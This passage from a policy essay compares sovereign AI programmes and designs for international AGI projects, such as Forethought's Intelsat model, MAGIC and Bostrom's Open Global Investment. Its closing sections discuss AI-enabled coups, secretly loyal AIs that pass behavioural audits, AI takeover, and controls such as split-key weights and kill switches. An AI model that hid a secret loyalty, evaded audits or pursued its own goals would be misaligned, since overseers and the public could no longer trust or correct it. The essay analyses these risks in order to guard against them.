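- It can hedge by mixing suppliers, as Japan does. Hedging takes a lot of expertise and may make every supplier suspicious.

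The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, also favours access. In its paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue that full self-sufficiency is too expensive and too slow for almost every country, and that any country shutting out the best systems to protect its sovereignty will end up depending on countries that use them. They describe a trade-off between control over AI, access to the frontier and coherent policy across government, and say no state can maximise all three. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by independent experts, considers both a European frontier project and guaranteed access to foreign models, but concentrates on access because a successful project would cost so much.

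These strategies depend on a guarantee from the same government that might break it. The Blair Institute's paper came out five months before the Fable 5 directive, which made no exception for close allies. A contract with Anthropic would not have protected access, because a company must obey its own government's export controls. Access therefore needs an agreement between governments, backed by something the supplier's government would not want to lose.

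Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), published after the shutdown, proposes a middle position called "modular sovereignty". Countries would pool the expensive parts, such as large training runs and data centres, and keep national control over how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers may reject a foreign-controlled system at any price. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so binding purchase commitments could give new suppliers a market without a new EU budget.

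Brookings accepts that American companies need European, Japanese and Korean equipment, but disagrees with Leicht about using this as leverage. It thinks the threat would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The two plans are closer on cost. Brookings expects even its narrower programme to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, compared with the tens of billions European governments can plausibly raise now.

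Washington may object to the modest version as well. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. The draft says members cannot also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It seems aimed at a new Chinese organisation but does not name China, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

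### Ambition and means

Leicht's figures imply that data centres would cost his project about $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips. This is a high estimate because he expects the project to pay more than the big American companies do. The table compares announced programmes with the cost of a one-gigawatt site, the size of the Stargate data centre planned for Abu Dhabi. The German, Saudi, South Korean and Emirati figures come from Chatham House.

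| Programme | Announced money | Share of a $50 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | 1.4% |
| European Future AI Initiative | over €1 billion, partly in kind | over 2% |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion | 2.5% |
| Canada's compute strategy | C$2 billion | 3% |
| Germany's federal AI package | €5 billion | 12% |
| EU gigafactories, public money | up to €10 billion | 23% |
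| Saudi Arabia's investment target | at least $20 billion | 40% |
| South Korea's sovereign AI plan | $75 billion | 150% |
| UAE infrastructure commitment | $200 billion | 400% |

The programmes run for different periods, and most also pay for things other than data centres, but those differences don't fully explain the gaps.

Britain's Sovereign AI Fund is worth about $675 million. If the government renewed it every year and spent all of it on one data center costing about $50 billion, paying for the data center would take 74 years, or 37 years at half that price. The chips would be obsolete long before then. Renting would not help much, since the whole fund would cover only about 16 days at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for xAI's Colossus cluster.

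Britain's sovereign AI fund works like a venture capital firm and was never meant to build superintelligence. It typically buys stakes of £1 million to £10 million in British companies and offers them time on public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol (ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*). Britain has separate plans for hardware, including £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030, according to the science and technology department's announcement *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The autumn 2026 budget added £140 million for sovereign AI, which the trade association techUK called modest by global standards in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

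In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, which are large AI data centres. It hopes its public money will attract at least €20 billion from investors, for a total of €30 billion. At the prices Leicht uses, that total would pay for about 0.7 gigawatts of capacity, and Brookings does not expect the first sites to open until about mid-2028. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone.

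On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). It is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and the governments are considering providing 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*). That is 0.4% of the number of chips in Leicht's plan. President Emmanuel Macron nevertheless told the launch conference that Europe could win the AI race (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)).

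Canada and Germany have their own national programmes. Leicht lists Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha together as one of the existing developers a joint project could absorb, though neither company is at the frontier.

South Korea's spending has produced more. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to the country's science ministry. The ministry counted eight Korean models for all of 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese. Brookings still rates the Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones. Japan's Noetra, a consortium with 44 investors, is building models for robots and factories, with the first due around 2028.

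### The chokepoints

Chips are the hardest obstacle. American companies design most leading chips, Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI compute. Song and colleagues put China's share at 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. A middle power that started designing its own chips today would still have to wait for capacity at the same factories.

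Energy is easier. Leicht proposes spreading the data centres across countries with spare power, such as nuclear in France and Finland and renewables in Scandinavia and Australia. He points out that Germany built gas import terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, so its government can build quickly when the threat is serious enough.

Skilled people are scarce and mobile. Britain produced DeepMind, then let Google buy it in 2014 for a little over $500 million, less than a hundredth of what Leicht now budgets for staff. In *The Two Empires of AI*, the British politician Tom Tugendhat and the technology executive Christopher Ahlberg write that DeepMind's building is in London but the sovereignty is in Mountain View, where Google is based. They think the Gulf states have the energy and money but not the researchers, while Britain has the researchers but not enough energy or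 money.

Europe could raise the capital. Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year. If the EU paid for all of it, that would be about 0.7% of its annual output. But every member state must approve the EU's long-term budget, and member states already compete over which country will host the data centres and whose company will lead.

Tugendhat and Ahlberg define AI sovereignty as the ability to build and run advanced systems "without external permission or dependence", and say that only the United States and China appear capable of this. Even the United States would struggle to meet such a strict definition, because its AI companies rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. It is protected because its suppliers also depend on it.

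Most "sovereign" projects still run on American hardware. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and the American chipmaker AMD is a founding partner of the new European laboratory. Owning chips is still better than renting a model, because a foreign government can order a company to switch off an online service within hours but cannot easily recall chips that are already in a data centre. Under an embargo, the owner could keep using its chips for years but could not replace or add to them. This would hurt a frontier laboratory almost at once and a hospital system more slowly.

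### Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus, which began when European governments pooled their struggling aircraft industries to compete with American manufacturers. Each country would contribute a national laboratory or company. The partners would share compute, train large models together and sell them under one brand. National bodies would then adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres.

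Tan and colleagues argue that national programmes fail because public laboratories produce research that few people use, while private champions cannot raise enough money or find enough customers. Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France. The researchers therefore propose starting with about four laboratories and building demand for existing open models before paying for a new $2 billion frontier model.

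Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and produced no competitor to the American companies. Airbus had a balance sheet, a product and customers with binding orders, while nobody at Gaia-X was responsible for delivering anything.

The Airbus comparison is less encouraging about how long it takes to catch up. Governments founded Airbus in 1970, but it didn't deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Airbus had that long because a Boeing plane doesn't help to design the next one. If AI systems speed up AI research, a consortium that spends its early years finding customers for weaker models may never catch up. Leicht's approach is meant for that case, while the Airbus approach suits a world in which AI becomes an ordinary industry.

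### Does anyone aim at superintelligence?

None of the national programmes described here has superintelligence as its stated goal. Chatham House concludes that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, and that middle powers mostly want to be ready for more capable AI and to lead in a few useful fields. India's programme focuses on public services and the country's many languages. Mistral has criticised what it calls the "religious" obsession with AGI. The new European laboratory will study models of the physical world and tools for science. The technology secretary said at the opening of the British fund that it would help British AI companies to start, grow and compete globally (Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*).

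The British fund has also invested in a more ambitious company, Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. The company is trying to build systems that discover new knowledge on their own instead of imitating human data. Even if it succeeded, the government would own only a small part of a private company and would not direct what it built. Leicht's project is the only one described here that would both try to build frontier AI and belong to the states that funded it, but he doesn't expect them to fund it.

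## Could several countries build it together?

Leicht's coalition would have to compete with the American laboratories. Most other plans for a joint project include the United States. Four designs cover the main choices:

- Governments would own "Intelsat for AGI", with the United States as majority shareholder, and would copy many of its rules from a satellite organisation of the 1960s. The philosopher William MacAskill worked out the details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI.
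- European governments and a few partners would run "CERN for AI" as a public laboratory. The institutional plan is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, from a Brussels think tank.
- The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, as Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose.
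- Under Open Global Investment, a private company would sell shares to people and governments everywhere. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, offers this as an alternative to government-run projects.

| Design | Owners | Who decides | Can others build frontier AI? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments, companies and other investors | Governments, by size of stake | Only with the project's approval | Loss of chips, AI trade and other benefits |
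| CERN for AI | European states and partners | Member countries, with two expert boards | Yes | No ban to enforce |
| MAGIC | States that sign the treaty | Bodies set up by treaty | No | Cloud companies, chip tracking, export controls |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, under the host country's law | Depends on the version | The host country's regulators |

Bostrom's proposed company would have private owners, so any superintelligence it built would not be sovereign. CERN for AI would be publicly owned, but its planners are aiming for trustworthy general-purpose AI, not superintelligence.

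### The real Intelsat and the real CERN

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts the history of Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. The US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to set up the network with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

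The United States had the technology and the money to do this alone. It shared the project partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and partly because officials did not want AT&T, the American telephone giant, to build a private network that served only rich countries.

Members voted in proportion to their telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes at first and never less than 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the Americans had to persuade at least some Europeans. On a few matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

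The Americans promised to renegotiate in return for early control of Intelsat. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped their share at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT. Member governments privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competitors had eroded its business and the Cold War had ended.

Advocates like this precedent because the leading country shared a valuable, strategically important technology, and because only two years passed between an act of Congress and a signed agreement. The negotiations were fast because few countries took part and those countries left the hardest questions for later.

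European governments founded CERN in 1954 to share equipment for particle physics that was too expensive for most of them to buy alone. Chatham House counts 23 member states and notes that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science. Each member has one vote in CERN's council, however much it pays. A commentary in the outlet Science Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, praises CERN for putting talent, money and machines in one place, and for sending visiting scientists home with what they have learned.

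CERN benefits from publishing its results and letting physicists take ideas home, but the same openness would be dangerous in a superintelligence project. Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could stop staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, from taking out code or models before they were safe.

The CERN for AI plan would at first limit membership to the European Union, its close economic partners and trusted countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The project would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that EU law provides for shared research. One expert board would check that the work kept to its mission and another would advise on scaling and deployment, but the member countries would have the final say. An earlier report from the same think tank, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, proposed a budget of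 €30–35 billion over three years. That is about a tenth of what Leicht's project would spend each year, but about thirty times the money announced for the European Future AI Initiative in December.

### Forethought's design

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, but Taiwan could buy in afterwards under the name Chinese Taipei.

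The project would divide its equity as follows:

- The United States would hold 52 percent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them.
- Countries "in good standing", meaning those that stop training frontier models and do not attack members, would share a reserve of 10 percent.
- Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

Founders would invest in proportion to their stakes. Only countries could vote, and any country with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, including which principles the AI follows, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

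The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. It would eventually build superintelligence. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding country part of the key.

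Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a developer would need permission to train a model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations and would have to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries that complied without joining would get cheap access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

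The larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks a project that was far ahead could stop for months at a time during an intelligence explosion without losing its lead. The arrangement would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, and the members would then negotiate a permanent one.

### What the votes would decide

With 52 percent, the United States could win every ordinary vote alone, but its power over major decisions depends on who else holds voting shares. The table assumes the eight other founders have equal stakes of about 1.9 percent each. "Points" are percentage points of total equity.

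| Who votes | Points voting | American share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds | Would five other founders be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None | Yes |
| Founders and the 10% reserve | 77 | 67.5% | None | Yes |
| Founders and states that bought all 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 | Yes |
| States hold and vote every share | 100 | 52% | 14.7 | No |

In the first two rows, the vote threshold does not restrain the United States. It matters only when more than 78 points are cast, because the country's 52 points are exactly two-thirds of 78. Otherwise the only restraint is the founder rule, which requires six of the nine founders to agree. The United States and its four Five Eyes partners are only five founders, so it would always need at least one of the chip-making countries. Any four of the other founders could block a major decision.

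If states held every share, the United States would also need other countries' votes to reach two-thirds. Five other founders would bring it to 61.4 points, 5.3 short. All nine founders together would have 67 points, a third of a point more than required, so they could still outvote the rest of the world if they agreed.

Companies could buy equity but not vote. If companies and private investors bought the whole 23 percent on sale, at most 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would permanently hold two-thirds of the votes. Selling shares to businesses might make the plan more popular with them, but it would also remove one of the two checks on Washington.

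The founder rule is therefore the main check on the United States, but the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be a mistake, but if governments signed that text, the United States could act alone from the start to amend the treaty, choose the contractor and refuse entry to countries whose votes would dilute its own.

The real Intelsat avoided this problem by counting the other members' votes separately. If the new project required American votes plus another 12.5 percent, and only founders voted, the United States would need 8.4 of the other founders' 15 points. If those founders had equal stakes, it would need five of the eight, the same number as under the founder rule.

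In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar explain why the voting weights would be fixed. They think that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, because its board would decide whose instructions the AI followed. If each person had a vote, a country could take over by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. If each country had a vote, as at CERN, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

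### Stopping everyone else

A joint project can make participants safer only if the work outside it stops or falls far behind. MAGIC has the strictest rule for outside work. Hausenloy and colleagues would set two limits on the computing power used in a training run. Runs above the lower limit would need monitoring and regular audits, and governments would prohibit runs above the higher limit by default. The consortium would be exempt.

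Cloud companies would enforce the limits, since they already track how much computing each customer uses. Member states would also track advanced chips and keep both the chips and the machines that make them from countries outside the agreement. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies meant to prevent human extinction from AI, also calls for the consortium and a global compute cap.

MAGIC's staff would begin with models about as capable as those of 2023 and try to prove them safe before building stronger ones. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The consortium would first release narrow tools, such as medical discoveries, and share them with every member. Its systems would stay off the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore, and its scientists could face prison for leaking secrets.

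Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single project might slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches, so they also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They do not address how to get governments to agree to either arrangement.

In 2023 they suggested a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of the one in Forethought's draft treaty. The right figure falls quickly because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If the requirement halved every year, a model that needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would need about 10<sup>24</sup> in ten years.

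In an intelligence explosion, the limit could become useless much faster. Forethought considers a case where algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. The same model would then need 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which a few dozen advanced chips could perform within weeks. Inspectors could not find every group of chips that small. The ban would depend on keeping the better algorithms secret, so Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

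### A company open to the world

Bostrom thinks selling shares in AI companies would be a simpler way to spread control than creating a treaty organisation. Courts and markets already protect shareholders, whereas governments would have to invent the treaty organisation's rules just as the technology was moving fastest. In one version of his model, several AI companies keep competing, as they do now, but with wider share ownership and stronger assurances for investors. In the other, the American government favours a single company, "AGI Corp", and impedes its rivals. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The American government could still block dangerous products but would promise not to nationalise the company.

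He prefers this to a joint government project partly because it could start immediately, and private investors and pension funds could pay for much of it. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a reason to oppose a seizure. Decisions would need the support of both the company and its government, while a state project would need only the government's approval. Rival states might also feel less need to race against or sabotage a company they partly owned.

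Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2 percent of humanity. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. But his model would have less of an advantage over a body that gave 48 percent of its equity to outsiders.

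Voting power can also be distributed very differently from shares. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If one share in a hundred had 1,000 votes and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. He says the numbers are illustrative and that votes should be widely spread, but founders and governments would have strong reason to demand the shares with the most votes.

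The events of 2026 give his model mixed support. Anthropic's court victory over the Pentagon shows that a private company can act as a check on a government. But foreign shareholders in Anthropic could have done nothing about the Fable 5 shutdown. If there had been only one AGI Corp, the Pentagon could not have turned to OpenAI and would have been under more pressure to take the company over.

Investors would also have to believe that the US government would not interfere, and its recent treatment of Intel and Anthropic gives them reason to doubt that. Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, so that no government could seize everything.

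He admits that an official partnership between governments might seem more legitimate than an American company, and that other countries might prefer one because most of AGI Corp's taxes would go to the United States. He also says he is not very confident in the model. His strongest point against the alternatives is that neither an Intelsat nor a CERN would stop competitors by itself. Both would need a ban on outside projects, and governments that agreed to one might also agree to protect AGI Corp in the same way. He concedes, however, that countries such as China might give up their own projects for a joint body but not for an American company.

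### Would Washington join?

American officials shared Intelsat to win goodwill that they could not have won with a purely American network. Current officials mostly want to stay ahead of China, so they would need different reasons to share superintelligence.

Forethought lists several reasons the United States might agree to build it with allies. Allies would share the cost. Their researchers, who might refuse to help one country dominate the world, would be more willing to take part, and some American scientists might be too. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could promise the project first claim on chips and the machines that make them. They could also threaten to withhold this equipment or sell it to China, and any ally could threaten to close its market to American AI.

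If the project cost $1 trillion, the eight other founders would pay $150 billion, less than a third of the budget for Leicht's moonshot, for a share of a project that started at the frontier. But the United States would still pay $520 billion, and Congress would have to approve most of it while American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of their own.

Whether countries build it together also depends on how important officials expect AI to be. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity, sharing the cost may persuade them. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they might pay almost anything, and their allies might make threats that would seem absurd today. MacAskill thinks the first case is more likely to occur, but that a joint project is more likely in the second. He may be too hopeful about the second, because officials who expected superintelligence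 within a year would also have the strongest reason to keep it to themselves.

The ban would be the hardest part to get through Congress. It would apply to American laboratories, and OpenAI is openly trying to build the automated AI researcher that the draft treaty would forbid outside the project. Every large developer that did not win the contract would probably lobby against the ban. Trump's refusal in September to put "brakes" on AI suggests that his administration would side with them.

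### Could members stop an American takeover?

The design relies on technical barriers because votes would not help the other members if an American president decided to keep the superintelligence the project had built.

The split key would use a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. The key would be the point where a random curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder would receive one other point on the curve. The curve would be of a type that any six points determine, while five points leave every possible key equally likely. Unlocking the weights would therefore take at least six founders.

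This protects a stored file well but a running model much less, because the chips have to use the unlocked weights. Half the project's chips would be in the United States, where the government could seize a data centre after the founders had approved its use.

The shutdown switches are meant for that situation. Bostrom suggests that data centres run only while they keep receiving coded messages from enough countries, because soldiers could easily defeat a "stop" signal by cutting the cable. Cutting the cable would then shut the centre down. With nine key-holders and four messages required, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines. But engineers with physical control of the building might eventually be able to replace the lock.

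MacAskill doubts that Washington would accept switches controlled by other countries in American data centres. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he offers a milder alternative in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. The other founders could then cut the United States off from their chips but not from its own.

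That would slow a takeover without preventing it, although the delay might give the allies time to respond. Forethought's 2025 study left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. The promise to renegotiate has the same weakness. In the early 1970s the United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat after other countries' technology had improved, but a government with superintelligence might gain bargaining power every month.

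MacAskill has other doubts about his own design. He says the specifics are almost certainly wrong and does not plan to develop it further. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. Since first writing the note, he has become "more hesitant" about whether such a project is desirable at all, because he now thinks a software-only intelligence explosion might be fairly mild and ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what people want.

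### If China stays out

China could join Forethought's project, but MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as a founder. Even if China bought the entire 23 percent on sale, the nine founders could outvote it on every major decision. It would also have to give up its own frontier models for a minority stake in a project dominated by its main rival. Because China already has capable laboratories, it would probably decline these terms.

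The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over Intelsat. It stayed out and in 1971 launched a competitor, Intersputnik, which remained tiny. But the Soviets had little use for an international network, because most of their long-distance traffic was domestic. They were also well behind in communications satellites, whereas China is far closer to the frontier in AI.

The members could still slow China down. Together they control the chipmaking machines and much of the other equipment that Chinese factories cannot yet replace, and a treaty would commit them all to withholding it. With a bigger lead, the project could pause for longer. But nine countries pooling their resources to reach superintelligence first would give Beijing a stronger reason for sabotage than one country would. Beijing would also have little reason to trust the founders' promise to respect its sovereignty.

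China's absence would do more harm to MAGIC, because its staff would deliberately move slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer systems to be less capable at first, a disadvantage they call a "safety tax", and a country outside the moratorium would not face it. Their plan therefore needs both the United States and China from the beginning. Open Global Investment does not need China to stop its own programme. It would let Chinese investors share the profits, which Bostrom thinks might make a rival programme slightly smaller or less urgent, though certainly not enough at present to end it.

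A project led by the United Nations could include China on more equal terms. Forethought considers that option more legitimate but less feasible, partly because it would be vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

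## Could such a project put too much power in too few hands?

A joint project's voting rules determine which governments have a say. But under any of the designs, a fairly small group of officials and engineers would run the most capable AI system, and they might use it to escape the control of voters, courts or member governments. How easily they could do so depends partly on whether anyone else has a comparable system.

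### One project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single centralised project with several separate ones. Hadshar and Davidson call the note rough, and they updated it in March 2025. They define centralising as the government merging the Western laboratories, most of which are American, or closing all but the leading one. They ask how this would affect racing, information security and the distribution of power.

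A single project would end the race among Western laboratories, but this might help less than it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete with one another and regulators could slow a race between companies without merging them. Competition also has benefits, since rival companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and have a reason to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

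A joint project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all the chips would speed up American work, and a country that is far ahead has room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also cancel the gain in speed. Hadshar and Davidson add that pausing might be politically hard for a project founded to beat China, however large its lead. That is a problem for MacAskill's hope that a joint project with a big lead could stop for months at a time.

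Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer systems to guard and could call on the government's best protection. But the weights would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies would try harder and perhaps start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson don't know which effect is larger. They expect the added security to help most against weaker thieves, because China has both the skill and the motive to keep trying.

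They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power, though unsure by how much. When there are several laboratories, people at one understand the technology well enough to spot a rival's wrongdoing and gain by exposing it. Competing companies also have to sell their best systems widely to keep their customers, which gives everyone else some of the same capability. Because there is only one president, a government can work much more closely with one project than with five, which makes the project and the government less independent of each other.

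The designers of a single project could offset some of this by licensing many companies to adapt and sell its models, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But a government can reverse these policies, whereas a company in a competitive market sells access because it would otherwise go bankrupt.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising development in a single project is "probably net bad", because it could lead to a permanent dictatorship and its benefits seem modest. They hold this view loosely and think that how well projects are run and regulated matters more than how many there are, so one well-run project could easily be better than several badly regulated ones.

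Some supporters of a merger say it will happen anyway, so people should start designing a good version now. Hadshar and Davidson agree that the design work should start now, but not that a merger is inevitable. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but that two can survive if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. They add that governments can stay informed through contracts without taking ownership. By December 2026 the United States had used contracts, threats and export controls but had not merged any laboratories, which fits their view so far.

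### The case for a single project

Critics of the note think it underestimates the security problem. If four laboratories hold similar models, a thief needs to steal from only the worst guarded, and four sets of employees know the secrets. If a foreign intelligence service has a 10 percent chance each year of stealing from any one laboratory, and the chances are independent, it has about a 34 percent chance of stealing from at least one. A single project would be riskier only if thieves were more than three times as likely to succeed against it as against an ordinary laboratory. Even if the project drew stronger attacks, that seems unlikely with government guards.

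The best answer is that the government could protect all four. If its help cut the risk to 3 percent for each, the chance of losing at least one model would fall to about 11 percent. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't do this. But they say they are not security experts, and list this among the ways their conclusion could be wrong.

The other main reply is that AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from everyone, may be a larger danger than dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimate, and a higher estimate can change whether a single project would reduce the overall danger. Suppose that a single project would cut the risk of takeover by a quarter but make dictatorship three percentage points more likely, and that the two outcomes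 are equally bad. If the risk of takeover is 8 percent, the project would lower it by two points, which is less than the risk of dictatorship it would add. If the risk is 40 percent, the reduction would be ten points, more than enough to outweigh the added risk of dictatorship.

A single project might not reduce the risk of takeover at all. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to intensify the race with China, which would leave less time for safety work. Anyone who supports a single project because they fear takeover most still has to show that it would go more slowly, and the governments that might create one mostly want to go faster.

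The worry about reducing access to the best AI services, even for a few years, is that the people who still have access might use that time to make their advantage permanent. Critics also say that reduced access is a small loss because people could wait, which would be true if they lost only convenience.

### How control of the AI could become control of the country

A coup needs soldiers to occupy the ministries and officials to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, a short book on democracy and AI, calls such refusals "implicit guardrails". Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under direct orders. Employees turn down unethical work, or do it and then tell the newspapers. As machines take over the work, these restraints disappear without any change in the law.

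A rough calculation shows how much human refusals might matter. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 people, each with a one in five chance of refusing. The order gets through about 1 percent of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the 20, it gets through about a third of the time. In reality, people watch one another, so refusals tend to come in groups, and a plot can succeed once enough people think it will. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene. It also notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, which is a reason to examine what protects them.

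In 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought report on how a small group might seize power once it no longer needs many human supporters. They identify three main dangers:

- Developers or officials may build AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader.
- Somebody may give the systems a loyalty that nobody else knows about.
- A few people may have sole access to the strongest capabilities.

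A government could openly decide that its military AI systems should obey the head of state, and many officials would regard that as an ordinary chain of command. Enlisted American soldiers swear to obey the president too, but officers swear their oath to the Constitution, and all soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. Much depends on how developers build that duty into AI systems. Under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, a system that checked each order against the law might refuse an illegal one, while a system that relied on the department's lawyers would refuse only what they had already ruled out.

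*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances the interests of a person or group while hiding this from others with a legitimate claim to know, including its developer. That person or group could be a laboratory executive, a faction within the government or a foreign state. If AI systems help build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on until it reaches systems that run ministries or command troops. A single project would make a secret loyalty easier to hide because fewer outside experts could look for it. Competition between projects also carries a risk, since executives in a hurry can more easily justify skipping the checks.

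Nobody has shown that such a plot is possible yet, though cruder versions already exist. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that today's models lack the intelligence and independence to scheme for a hidden master in every situation, but may gain them in the near future. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that demonstration models have gone undetected in audits that examined only their behaviour. It also mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders noticed this, so it is stronger evidence that a product can favour one person's views than that anyone could hide a serious plot.

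A small group can end up with sole access to a powerful AI for good reasons. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of users because the public could have misused it. Restricting a superintelligence in the same way would give a few insiders abilities that no police force, newspaper or opposition party could match, and they might not need soldiers to take power. 80,000 Hours considers a group with so much skilled AI labour that it could out-plan and out-persuade an entire state. It admits that this sounds like science fiction and would probably require a very large intelligence explosion.

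The risks of a coup and an AI takeover are harder to separate than the comparison above suggests. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that people who seize power with AI have to trust it, because they no longer have enough human allies to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup's leaders would have removed most of the obstacles to its taking over.

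### Losing democracy without a coup

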